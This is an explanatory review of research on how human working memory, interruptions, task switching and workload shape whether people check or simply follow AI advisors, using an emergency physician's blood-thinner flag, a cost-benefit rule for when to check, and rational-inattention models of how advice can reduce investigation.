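# How limited human attention affects reliance on AI advisors in high-stakes decisions

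## Human attention and what an AI advisor asks of it

An AI advisor is an AI system that gives information or recommendations to a person who makes the final decision. It may flag a problem, gather background, propose a course of action or forecast the outcome of each option. People use such systems in medicine, finance and industry, where a mistake can lose a great deal of money or kill someone. Whether the advice improves decisions depends partly on how often it is right and partly on the person receiving it, who has other work to do, can keep only a few things in mind at once, and becomes slower and less accurate when switching tasks. Psychologists have measured these limits for most of a century, mostly with digits, tones and lists of words. Their results help explain why people follow some advice without checking it and leave the rest unread.

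Suppose an emergency physician has six patients. She is halfway through a prescription for the patient in bay 2 when an AI advisor flags the patient in bay 5, who came in short of breath. The advisor puts the chance of a blood clot in the lung at 70% and recommends a blood thinner now, before the scan. The physician can rely on the flag and order the drug. She can check it by opening the chart, looking for a recent operation or a bleeding ulcer, and reading the kidney results before deciding. Or she can ignore it and finish the prescription, perhaps meaning to come back later.

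Reliance means acting on the advice, whether or not the person has checked it. Checking means spending time or effort before acting to find out whether the advice is right. A physician who checks the advice may then follow it or overrule it, so checking and reliance can go together.

The flag is one of many demands on the physician's attention. Westbrook (2010), in *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion*, timed emergency doctors in a 400-bed teaching hospital and found that they were interrupted 6.6 times an hour. Interruptions occurred during 11% of all tasks, and more than once during 3.3%. The doctors multitasked for 12.8% of their working time, and they appeared to delay or never resume a significant share of the interrupted tasks. The six patients, the half-written prescription and the flag together make up the physician's workload, the demand that all current tasks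 place on a person's attention and time.

### How much fits in working memory

Working memory is the small store where a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds. The physician uses it to keep the bay 2 dose in mind while she reads about bay 5. The popular figure of seven items for its size goes back to Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), though the number was not really Miller's point.

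Miller observed that immediate memory is limited by the number of items, rather than by how much information they carry. People can repeat back about nine binary digits (ones and zeros), and about five one-syllable words drawn at random from a list of a thousand. Each of those words carries roughly ten times as much information as a binary digit, so if information were the limit, someone who manages nine digits should manage only about one word. Miller called these items chunks, and learning changes what counts as one. A beginner in radiotelegraphy hears every dot and dash separately, then starts to hear letters, then words and whole phrases, and remembers longer messages as the chunks grow. Similarly, an experienced physician presumably takes in "septic" as one chunk, while a student has to remember the fever, the pulse and the blood pressure separately.

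Grouping takes practice, though. Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught volunteers to rename groups of binary digits as single numerals, such as 5 for 101. After five or ten minutes of study, they all remembered more digits than before, but fewer than the arithmetic implied, apparently because they lost part of the next group while still translating the last one. Smith then practiced the codes extensively himself and could repeat about 40 binary digits. Users of an advisor that reports its findings as an unfamiliar score are in the same position as Smith's volunteers, because the score reduces what they have to remember only once they no longer have to work out what it means.

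Miller suspected that the number seven was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence", and later work has lowered the figure. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) collected experiments that stop people from grouping or rehearsing items, for instance by showing too many at once or by making people repeat a single word. The average was about four chunks, within a range of three to five. Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use at the time. Someone who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters fbicbsibmirs has four chunks to remember instead of twelve separate letters.

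Some researchers dispute the four-item limit. Cowan lists seven rival views, including that the limit is set by elapsed time rather than the number of items, that storage and processing have separate limits, and that each task has its own limit and there is no general one. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, a later paper, still treats the definition and measurement of the limit as debated. The dispute matters less for designing an advisor than one might expect, because a fairly ordinary decision exceeds a limit of seven items as well as one of four.

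In Bay 5, for example, the physician might have three options: give the blood thinner now, scan first, or watch and wait. The consequences that matter to her are the clot getting worse, a serious bleed, kidney damage from the scan's dye, and the hours the patient will occupy a bed. Three options with four consequences each make twelve values, or twenty-four if each value is a range with a low and a high end.

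She also has to compare the values while keeping them in mind. Cowan excludes tasks in which intermediate results take up some of the space needed for storage, such as comparing each item in a stream with the one three places back, because this extra load can explain why they are hard even with only three items to track. Comparing treatments is that kind of task, so the usable limit is probably below four.

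People are especially likely to lose track of which value belongs to which option. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) tested people on word lists of varying length. Longer lists led to more errors, mostly because people answered with another word from the same list; they very rarely gave a word that was not on it. They still knew the words but had lost track of where each one belonged. By analogy, the physician may well remember that one option carried a 6% risk of bleeding but attach the figure to the wrong option, which is arguably worse than forgetting it.

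An obvious way around this is to compare the options on one consequence at a time. She could decide which option is best for clots, remember the result, and then move on to bleeding. This works if she can judge each consequence separately, but less well when one answer depends on the others, as when the bleeding risk is worth taking only if a clot is likely and the scanner is busy for hours. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) reports a test of this harder case. Participants interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on the values of the rest, so they had little opportunity to break the problem into parts. They were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on a five-way interaction.

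A physician can work with twelve values much more easily when they are written down or on a screen, because she has to remember only the two or three she is comparing. Grouping findings also helps, as when "low bleeding risk" stands for a normal platelet count, no ulcer and no recent surgery. But the label doesn't show which findings went into it, and if the AI advisor supplied it, she may never learn that the advisor didn't account for the patient's ulcer.

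### The cost of turning to the flag

The flag also interrupts another task, and people lose time and accuracy when they switch tasks. This loss is called a switch cost. Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, showed people pairs of characters and had them classify either the digit as odd or even, or the letter as consonant or vowel. The task changed on every second trial, or every fourth in the final experiment, so everyone knew when a change was coming. The switch cost shrank as preparation time grew to 0.6 seconds, but a large effect remained even with 1.2 seconds, all of it on the first trial of the new task. *Task switching* (2003), a review of this research, adds that people usually also make more errors just after a switch. When switches come at random, as flags do, recovery tends to take a few trials instead of one.

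The delay from switching tasks hardly matters by itself in an emergency department. In task-switching experiments, each switch adds between roughly a tenth of a second and about a second. Even at a full second per switch, 6.6 interruptions an hour, each requiring one switch away from the task and one back, would add only about thirteen seconds an hour. If interruptions by an advisor do real damage, most of it must have another cause.

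Losing one's place is a better candidate. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, gave 300 students a repeating sequence of seven steps, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. At each step, the students made a small choice about characters on a screen, such as whether one was underlined or italic (U), or red or yellow (R). About every six steps, an interruption required them to type a few characters before resuming where they had left off. Typing two letters took 2.8 seconds on average and doubled the rate at which students resumed at the wrong step. Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds and tripled it.

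The students made no more mistakes than usual within the steps, however, and their response times showed only a weak effect. Researchers call the pause between the end of an interruption and the next step of the main task the resumption lag, and on this evidence it is a smaller problem than resuming at the wrong step. A physician who glances at a flag for three seconds and returns to her prescription may skip the allergy check. She may also take longer to resume than the students did, because they had a familiar word to tell them what came next, and a half-finished clinical task seldom provides such a cue.

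In *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*, Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018) observed physicians at work and found that errors were associated with working memory capacity as well as the factors in the title. These associations don't establish the cause, since a bad hour in an emergency department may bring both more interruptions and harder cases. But they fit the laboratory results, where the experimenters controlled the interruptions.

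The physician might instead try to read the flag while finishing the prescription. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews what happens when two signals come in quick succession and each calls for its own response. The second response slows as the gap between the signals shrinks, often by nearly a tenth of a second for each tenth of a second taken off the gap. This happens even though the tasks are trivial, most of them taking less than a second, and even when one response uses the hand and the other the voice or the foot. Surprise doesn't explain the slowing, because it persists when the gap is always the same.

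Pashler attributes the slowing to a bottleneck in choosing a response, and probably in retrieving memories too. A person can perceive a second signal while still choosing a response to the first, but can't choose a response to the second until the first choice is made. When the first signal needs no response, there is very little slowing. This suggests that flags that only inform may delay a physician less, though the physician must first decide whether a flag needs a response.

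In 1973, Daniel Kahneman described attention as a single pool of mental capacity, with tasks interfering when together they demand more than the pool holds. Christopher Wickens's multiple-resource theory instead proposes several pools. Looking and listening draw on partly separate ones, as do processing spatial and verbal material, and perceiving and responding. Kahneman's account implies that reading the flag aloud helps only if listening takes less effort than reading, whereas Wickens's implies that a spoken flag should interfere less with reading a chart even if it is just as demanding as a written one.

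*Central interference in driving* offers some support for both the bottleneck account and Wickens's. People in a driving simulator braked when the brake lights of the car ahead came on, and also reported, by hand or by voice, how many times a light or a sound had occurred. The closer together the two tasks came, the later they braked, even though braking is among a driver's best-practised responses. Performance on the counting task depended heavily on whether people saw or heard the signal and whether they answered by hand or by voice. A spoken flag may therefore leave the physician's eyes free for the chart, but she would still have to choose the dose and respond to the flag one after the other.

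An advisor that is usually right also leaves the person to watch for its rare mistakes, and people are poor at keeping watch for long periods. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step around a plain dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists now call the vigilance decrement. The size of the effect may not carry over to a busy emergency department, where nobody is bored in the same way. But an advisor's wrong flags, like the double steps, are rare and look much like the ordinary signals around them.

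### Relying too much, too little, or for bad reasons

The physician over-relies if the flag about bay 5 is wrong and she follows it by ordering the blood thinner. She under-relies if the flag is right and she dismisses it or never reads it. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and not when it is wrong.

These terms classify a decision by whether the advice was correct, regardless of how much effort the person put into checking it. A physician who orders the recommended drug without checking has relied appropriately if the advice happens to be correct, while one who checks carefully but misreads a blood result and follows wrong advice has over-relied. A single case therefore reveals little about how someone uses an advisor, and a designer needs many cases, including some where the advice is wrong.

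Automation bias, the tendency to give an automated recommendation too much weight against other available evidence, is one explanation of why people over-rely. It can produce two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person does the wrong thing because the system recommended it. For example, a physician gives a recommended blood thinner even though the chart shows a bleeding ulcer. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Suppose the patient in bay 3 also has a clot, but the advisor doesn't flag it. The physician takes the missing flag to mean that there is no clot, even though the patient's leg is visibly swollen. Anyone who reviews only the advisor's flags will miss this error.

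Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. So failing to check is not always complacent. If an advisor errs once in ten thousand cases and the error is harmless, not checking its answers is a sensible way to save time. But it would be complacent not to check an advisor that errs once in twenty cases about blood thinners.

In-Mind's *Understanding the mind-AI connection*, an overview in a psychology magazine, uses "automation bias" more loosely, for any tendency to overtrust AI output, and links it to limited attention. It also says that when an AI system presents too much information, people can disengage and then either ignore the output or hand the decision over to the system. A designer who knows only that a physician is overloaded therefore can't predict which of these she will do. The overview also mentions research in which people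 with more working memory tended to benefit from higher levels of automation, while people with less often had difficulty. This makes it harder to expect that an advisor will mainly help those with the least capacity to spare.

### Context, predicted consequences and the price of judging them

To judge the flag, the physician needs to know what is going on in bay 5. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, calls this situation awareness and divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The physician perceives a low oxygen reading, a fast pulse and a note about a knee operation ten days ago. She understands that together these fit a clot. She projects that if nobody treats the clot, the patient may get much worse within hours.

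The advisor can supply material for each level. Context, such as the oxygen reading and the operation, helps the physician perceive and understand the situation, especially with a note on why it matters. Predicted consequences help her project what would follow from each option, and they should include the advisor's uncertainty. She will find it hard to judge a forecast without the facts behind it. A 6% risk of bleeding may look acceptable until she finds out that the advisor had no record of the ulcer. More material is not automatically better, however, because every added item takes up some of her limited working memory.

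Advice saves the physician attention because she no longer has to search six charts for the patient in danger, assemble the facts or work out twelve forecasts herself. But judging the advice requires attention to much the same things: the chart, the operation, the ulcer and the chance of a bleed. Checking everything would mean doing all the original work as well as reading the flag, while checking nothing would save time but leave the patient in bay 5 to bear the consequences of any mistake the advisor makes. A designer would like checking to take less effort than the original decision and still catch the mistakes that matter, even when the physician has five other patients and a half-written prescription.

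## Working out how much checking a person can afford

A check is worth making when it should save more than it costs. How much it saves depends on how likely the advice is to be wrong, how likely the check is to reveal the error, and how much the error would cost. Multiplying the three gives the average loss that a check avoids, so a person should check when

(chance the advice is wrong) × (chance a check catches the error) × (loss from the error) > cost of the check

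The effort of checking and the harm from errors can both be conveniently measured in time. Suppose the physician needs 3 minutes to check a flag, the check catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error does harm equivalent to losing 60 minutes, perhaps an hour spent treating a side effect. When the advice is wrong, a check saves 0.8 × 60 = 48 minutes on average. Checking therefore saves more time than it takes if the advice is wrong more than 3/48 of the time, which is 6.25%, or one case in 16.

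How much a 3-minute check matters depends on what else she has to do. If other patients need her and every minute of delay counts double, the check counts as 6 minutes and the threshold for checking rises to 12.5%. If the advisor errs in 10% of cases, she should therefore check it on a quiet night but not on a busy evening.

The size of the loss can matter far more. If the loss from an uncaught error is 100 times as large, the threshold falls to 0.0625%, or one case in 1,600, and doubling the value of the physician's time raises it only to 0.125%. High stakes should nearly always justify a 3-minute check, because the advisor would have to be extremely reliable, and the physician would have to know it, before she could justify skipping one.

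The chance of error has to be specific to the case at hand, because an average can mislead. If an advisor is wrong in 2% of routine cases and 20% of unusual ones, and one case in ten is unusual, its overall error rate is 3.8%. That is below the 6.25% threshold, so someone who knew only the average would never check. She would be right to skip checking routine cases, but she would also skip the unusual ones, where the error rate is more than three times the threshold.

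People can also easily overestimate how many errors a check catches. If the advisor missed the patient's ulcer because nobody entered it in the chart, rereading the chart won't reveal it, but asking the patient might. With the original 60-minute loss, a 3-minute check that catches only 10% of errors isn't worth doing unless the advice is wrong at least half the time.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive a formal version of the rule that favors checking slightly less. In their model, catching an error helps only if the person then gets the answer right, and redoing the work also takes effort. If the physician decides correctly 75% of the time on her own and takes 10 minutes to do so, catching an error saves 0.75 × 60 − 10 = 35 minutes instead of 60. The threshold for checking therefore rises from 6.25% to 10.7%. People in the model can also choose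 how thoroughly to check. Early effort catches the obvious errors and later effort catches fewer, so a person should stop once another minute of checking is likely to save less than a minute.

A check can also lead the physician to reject good advice. If that happens in 2% of the cases where the advice was right, and each such rejection loses the same 60 minutes, the original threshold rises to about 8.5%. These corrections make little difference to a decision where the loss is 6,000 minutes, but they matter for the many smaller decisions that compete with it for her time.

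### Twenty cases and thirteen checks

The rule so far applies only when there is time for every worthwhile check. Suppose 20 flagged cases arrive in an hour and each takes 1 minute to read and decide without checking. That leaves 40 minutes, enough for 13 checks of 3 minutes each, so seven cases go unchecked however high the stakes are.

If the advice is wrong in 10% of these cases and each uncaught error loses 6,000 minutes, each check prevents an average loss of 480 minutes. The seven missing checks would together have prevented a loss of 3,360 minutes. Reminding the physician how serious the errors are won't prevent any of this loss, because she has no time left for more checks.

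A shorter check of 2 minutes would let her check all 20 cases within the hour. Even if it caught only 60% of errors, it would catch more in total than 13 thorough checks spread at random over the 20 cases, which would catch 52%. The alternatives are to send her fewer cases or to give some of them to a colleague.

If she doesn't have time for every worthwhile check, she should prioritize the ones that avoid the most loss per minute. To rank the cases, she would multiply the chance of error, the chance of catching it and the loss, as before, and then divide by the minutes the check takes. The figures below are invented.

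| Flag | Chance it is wrong | Chance a check catches the error | Loss if uncaught (minutes) | Time to check (minutes) | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic dose | 5% | 90% | 200 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Blood thinner | 10% | 80% | 600 | 3 | 16 |
| Possible spinal infection | 1% | 50% | 6,000 | 10 | 3 |
| Follow-up appointment | 20% | 80% | 15 | 2 | 1.2 |

The antibiotic dose ranks first mainly because checking it takes half a minute. A mistake about the spinal infection would cause by far the largest loss, but it ranks third because checking it is slow and often inconclusive. The follow-up appointment ranks last, even though it is the flag most likely to be wrong. Each of the four checks would be worth doing on its own, and the spinal infection is still worth 10 minutes if anyone has them, so it is a good case to hand to a colleague.

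The ranking also gives a value for the physician's time. If she has only three and a half minutes, the last check that fits is the one on the blood thinner, which avoids 16 minutes of loss for each minute spent. Using those minutes for anything else makes sense only if it yields more than 16 minutes of benefit per minute. The earlier example doubled the value of her time as a rough guess at this figure, which may be much higher on a bad evening.

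Working memory is too limited for anyone to do these calculations mentally for 20 patients. A designer can estimate the losses and checking times in advance, and the advisor can estimate its chance of error in each case, so the flags can be sorted before the physician sees them. However, the advisor's estimates of its own errors may be wrong. If it has no record of the ulcer, it may estimate a very low chance of error for the blood thinner and place that flag near the bottom of the list.

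Even a poor sorting score can be useful, though. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) models someone who can screen many items with little effort but verify only a few. Ranking the items by a rough score and verifying the top ones yields more information than verifying at random. The extra gain grows with the square root of the number screened, so screening four times as many items doubles it. The model covers cases where the few items worth verifying are hidden among many. When checks are very scarce, more screening adds little unless some items' scores clearly stand out from the rest.

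The physician, by contrast, can check 13 of 20 flags. Perfect sorting would raise the share of errors she catches from 52% to 80%, and a mediocre score would raise it by less. With time for only 2 checks in 20, random checking catches 8% of errors, and even a score that picks out flags twice as likely as average to be wrong would double that. Sorting is therefore most valuable when checks are scarcest. However, You measures the gain in information, so a designer who adopts the method still has to weight the scores by how serious each error would be.

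### How advice changes what people look into

The calculations above treat a check as a test of the advice. But a physician also investigates on her own, and advice can change what she investigates, or whether she investigates at all. Economists study this with models of rational inattention, which originated with Christopher Sims. In these models, information is available but takes effort to attend to. People choose what to examine, and how closely, by weighing the effort against how much it would improve their decisions, and they deliberately ignore the rest.

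Most of these models measure effort by the amount of uncertainty it removes. Going from a 50% chance of a clot to near certainty takes much more effort than getting there from 95%. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain.

People who allocate attention this way can reason correctly and still be badly prepared for rare events. In *Inattention to Rare Events*, Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011) asked why people were so unprepared for the global financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. In their model, people prepare least for a situation that is unlikely, that calls for an action unrelated to the usual one, and in which people benefit from doing what others are doing. A wrong flag from a usually reliable advisor has at least the first two of these features.

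Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, use rational inattention to model a person who receives a machine's prediction and can then investigate further. In their model, the prediction always improves overall accuracy, but it can make one kind of error more common. It can also lead the person to put in more effort than she would have without it, and this happens when she is most short of attention, such as under time pressure or while multitasking. For example, a physician who is too busy to look into a 3% chance of a clot may assume there isn't one, but if the machine's flag raises the chance to 40%, she has a reason to open the chart.

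Their model has two possible states and two possible actions. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that with three states, accurate advice can make decisions worse. In their example, a clinician decides whether to treat a patient who has one of three possible conditions. Treatment is worth 3 if the condition is severe, 1 if it is low-risk, and −3 if it makes the treatment harmful. Not treating is worth 0. The clinician can test before deciding, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty the tests remove. The last two columns of the table come from solving their model.

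| Condition | Share of patients | Value of treating | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% |
| Low-risk | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% |
| Treatment harmful | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |

Without AI or tests, treating everyone would lose 1.2 per patient on average, so the clinician would treat nobody. Testing is worthwhile because it can find the severe patients, and it also identifies some of the low-risk ones. With testing, the clinician's decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average, and subtracting 0.244 for the tests leaves a net value of 0.120.

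Now the clinician has an AI system that detects with perfect accuracy whether the condition is severe. She treats the 10% of patients with a severe condition without testing and gains 3 each time. For the other 90%, she knows there is a one in three chance that the condition is low-risk and a two in three chance that treatment would be harmful. A perfect test would gain her 1 in a third of these cases, or 0.333 on average, but would use attention worth about 0.637. Less thorough tests aren't worth the attention either, so she stops testing and treats none of these patients.

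The value of her decisions has fallen about 18%, from 0.364 to 0.300 per patient. The AI helped her find every severe patient and avoid the few harmful treatments, but all the low-risk patients, nearly half of whom she used to treat, now go untreated. Chen and colleagues call this concentrated shutdown. The clinician made no mistake, because she believed accurate news exactly as much as she should have. Since she has stopped testing, her net value rose from 0.120 to 0.300.

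Whether this is harm depends on who bears the effort of testing and what happens to the time saved. Chen and colleagues judge the advice by decision quality alone, because the effort is often private to the decision maker and hard for an outside analyst to observe. A low-risk patient who misses a useful treatment would probably judge it the same way. But if the clinician has seven other flags she couldn't get to, the saved effort may help another patient, and the net figure is then the better guide.

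In the second example, a person sorts cases into four classes, three serious and one routine. Correctly classifying a serious case is worth 30, and correctly classifying a routine one is worth only 5. A case has a 12.7% chance of belonging to each serious class and a 62% chance of being routine. Without advice, the person ignores the routine class, because guessing "routine" is worth less on average than guessing any one of the serious classes. She puts all her effort into telling the three serious classes apart, and her decisions are worth 4.594.

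In 80% of cases, the AI's advice then raises her estimate of the chance of the routine class to 70% and lowers her estimate for each serious class to 10%. This makes "routine" an attractive answer, so she starts choosing it and puts less effort into telling the serious classes apart. In the other 20%, the advice raises her estimates for the serious classes, and she continues to ignore the routine one. Overall, the value of her decisions falls to 4.567, but her net value rises from 4.192 to 4.349 because she investigates less. Chen and colleagues call this attention dilution.

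Dilution causes a loss of only about 0.6%. Chen and colleagues chose the numbers in both examples to show that harm is possible, and they don't estimate how often real decisions meet the conditions for it. They also prove that, with entropy costs, this kind of harm can't arise in classification problems where every class has the same stakes, or where there are only three classes.

Advice can't cause this harm when a decision has only two possible states. If the only question is whether there is a clot, the physician's belief is a single number, the probability of a clot. Testing is worthwhile while that probability is in an uncertain middle range, so she tests until it reaches one end of the range, say 5% or 90%. If the advice leaves her inside the range, she still tests until she reaches one of the same two ends. If it takes her past an end, she is more certain than her own testing would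 have made her. Either way, her decisions can't get worse on average. With three states, advice can settle one question and leave her with too little reason to investigate another.

Bay 5 has more than two states, because the physician needs to know about the ulcer as well as the clot. Without the flag, she might have opened the chart to look for signs of a clot and come across the ulcer there. If the flag convinces her about the clot, she no longer has that reason to open the chart.

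Making the advice more accurate doesn't reliably solve the problem. Chen and colleagues show that whenever a harmful kind of advice exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers decision quality and then raises it. Quality recovers only when the advice is good enough to replace the investigation people stopped doing because of it. They recommend recording follow-up tests, chart reviews and searches, as well as final decisions, when auditing an advisor.

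### Are skipped checks a bias or a sensible economy?

People in these models leave a great deal unchecked even though none of them is biased, which complicates the usual explanation that people miss errors because they are complacent. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) cites a poll in which more than half of the leading airline captains thought complacency was the leading cause of aviation accidents. Complacency means monitoring too little, and nobody can judge that without working out the optimal amount.

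The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a similar objection in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the term in accident investigations, quotes them: "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". A physician who checks the 13 cases most worth checking and misses an error in one of the other seven has monitored as well as anyone could. An investigator who looks only at the missed error can't tell her apart from a physician who checked nothing.

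*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where people handle several tasks and automation handles one. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. When it was applied to data from an earlier experiment, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient as they got used to the automation. The best way to monitor in this model did not depend on how reliable the automation was, while the checking rule allows fewer checks as errors become rarer. Whether the same behavior looks complacent can therefore depend on which model is used.

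*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiments supporting the economy account. Earlier studies had found that people followed wrong AI advice about as often with an explanation as without one, and many researchers had attributed this to cognitive bias. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations hadn't made the advice easier to check. Reading an explanation of an answer about a text, for example, can take as much effort as reading the text.

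Experimenters asked online workers to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. In small and medium mazes, which are easier to solve unaided, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance. When the path was given as a list of directions instead ("left, up, right"), people over-relied about as much as they did with no explanation.

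In a small follow-up, the path turned blue where it went through a wall, which made the error obvious. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions. This fits the economy account, but it doesn't show that people chose to check more, because the blue path also makes a quick glance more likely to catch an error, and the experimenters measured only whether people accepted wrong suggestions.

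The experiment on payment is more informative about choice, because the display stayed the same and only the reward changed. People earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they over-relied less at 50 cents. Roughly one suggestion in five was wrong, so by the checking rule a perfect check was worth about 0.2 cents at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. The basic pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that wage, the lower bonus justified less than a second of checking and the higher one about half a minute, so accepting suggestions unchecked for a 1-cent bonus was hardly irrational.

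More recent work also finds that people respond to stakes. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could earn money for correct answers asked for AI advice much less often, and were right more often when advice was available. On the effort of checking, the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) finds that the more reliable improvements come from features that make answers easier to verify, such as links to sources. An explanation may only make an answer feel complete. Much of the review's evidence comes from related tasks rather than from customers using a company's advisor.

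These conditions differ from those in an emergency department, and Vasconcelos and colleagues say their results may not carry over to high-stakes decisions. The explanations in their study were also better than those real AI systems give, because every wrong answer came with a path that visibly crossed a wall.

Other evidence counts against the economy account, at least in its strict form. In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), people studied a grid knowing that they would later see another participant's guess about it. The experimenters had paid some of these other participants more for accuracy than others. People spent significantly less time on the grid when their partner had the weaker incentive, whereas someone economizing on attention should study the grid more closely when the coming guess is less reliable. The partners were human, and people may treat a machine differently, but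 rational-inattention models of advice depend on the assumption that people make up for less reliable advice by paying more attention themselves.

Rationing checks can also go wrong when people misjudge the error rate. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who can solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They learn the truth about the AI only when they verify, and using it unchecked leaves them with a vaguer and more favorable impression. This can badly mislead even a careful person. Suppose an advisor is wrong in 10% of cases and a check catches 80% of errors, so about one check in twelve finds an error. There is a 43% chance that a physician's first ten checks find nothing. She might reasonably conclude that the error rate is below the 6.25% threshold and stop checking, after which she would be unlikely to discover her mistake.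 Using one or two of her 13 checks on randomly chosen cases would sacrifice some immediate benefit but keep her estimate up to date.

Even an unbiased worker who correctly calculates how much to check may leave the institution worse off. In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers weigh their own rewards and effort, which differ from those of the institution that employs them. In their standard figures, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Suppose the worker is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile. Success rather than failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. If doing the task by hand takes effort worth 2.5 to the worker, handing it to the AI unchecked saves that 2.5 and loses only 1.4 in expected success, a net gain of 1.1. The institution loses 2.6 in expected success and gets back 0.75 from the saved effort, a net loss of 1.85.

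The change can also be sudden. In this model, a worker does best by handing over either all tasks of a given kind or none, so a slight improvement in the AI can move her from doing all of those tasks herself to accepting all of the AI's work on them unchecked. A manager who expects checking to decline gradually as the AI improves may get no warning.

Bias and economy both predict that people will check less under heavy workload, so seeing this drop doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test would remove the good reasons for skipping a check by giving people spare time, telling them the advisor's true error rate, and attaching a penalty they care about to each error. If the advice is wrong 20% of the time and each uncaught error wastes 60 minutes, a 10-second check that catches 80% of errors prevents an average loss of 9.6 minutes. If people understand these figures and have nothing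 else to do but still don't check, it is hard to say they are economizing.

A defender of the economy account could explain any skipped check by saying that the person finds checking very unpleasant, so experimenters need to measure the unpleasantness separately. Vasconcelos and colleagues used a method that could do this. They offered people 100 credits to do a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits to do it with an explanation as well, and adjusted the smaller offer until people were indifferent between the two. People gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions. An experimenter could use the same method to measure how many credits each person would give up to avoid a check, and then predict which checks that person will skip. If people skip many checks that are worth more to them than that amount, that would be evidence against the economy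 account.

The clearest sign of bias would be people following the advisor even after they have seen evidence that it is wrong. Suppose the physician opens the chart, reads about the ulcer, understands that it makes the blood thinner dangerous, and orders the drug anyway because the advisor recommended it. Saving effort can't explain her decision, because she has already done the check. If people instead nearly always overrule the advisor once they have seen such evidence, and mostly skip the checks that are worth least, the time and effort that checking takes better explains the errors they miss.

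## Predicting how workload and time pressure change reliance

Under the checking rule, a physician with less time should check fewer flags. The rule doesn't predict whether she will follow the unchecked flags or leave them unread, and a designer needs to know which is more likely. Slowing busy people down may help if they follow every flag, but if they already ignore the advisor, it would only give them another reason to do so.

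Experimenters have increased workload or time pressure by giving people other tasks at the same time, limiting the time for each decision, or asking for many decisions in a row. This mostly made people rely more on the advice, often by a modest amount. But in some experiments it made no clear difference, and in others people relied on the advice less.

### Other tasks at the same time

The idea that busy people become complacent comes from aviation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the experimenters recorded whether people noticed them. For some people, the routine's reliability stayed constant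 at a high or low level, and for others it switched between the two every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

When watching the systems was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so the failures weren't hard to see. They missed failures when they also had to steer, so boredom doesn't explain the misses, though it might have for Mackworth's volunteers. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also concludes that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

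In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025) tested how workload and task priority affect reliance on an AI system. Thirty people directed simulated drones while handling several tasks, and the AI helped with one of them by raising alerts and offering simple explanations. Everyone worked at three workload levels, and at each level the AI-supported task had high priority in one condition and low priority in another. As workload rose, people did worse on the AI-supported task and relied on the AI more, especially when the task had low priority. They also verified a smaller share of the alerts, even though many were false.

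Alami and colleagues regard the greater use of alerts as proper offloading and the drop in verification as a problem. We can use the checking rule to set a rough limit on how much of the drop was reasonable. Suppose 40% of alerts are false and a check catches 80% of the false ones. A check then prevents, on average, 32% of the harm an error would cause, so skipping it makes sense only if the burden of checking is at least about a third as great as that harm. That could be true for a low-priority task on a very busy screen, but it is unlikely for a decision about a blood thinner.

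Priority significantly affected how often people used the explanations, but workload did not. Alami's dissertation, *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, which combines a case study with two experiments, also concludes that high workload and low priority both impair the proper use of such systems. Designers therefore need to know how much people care about the task the advisor supports, as well as how busy they are.

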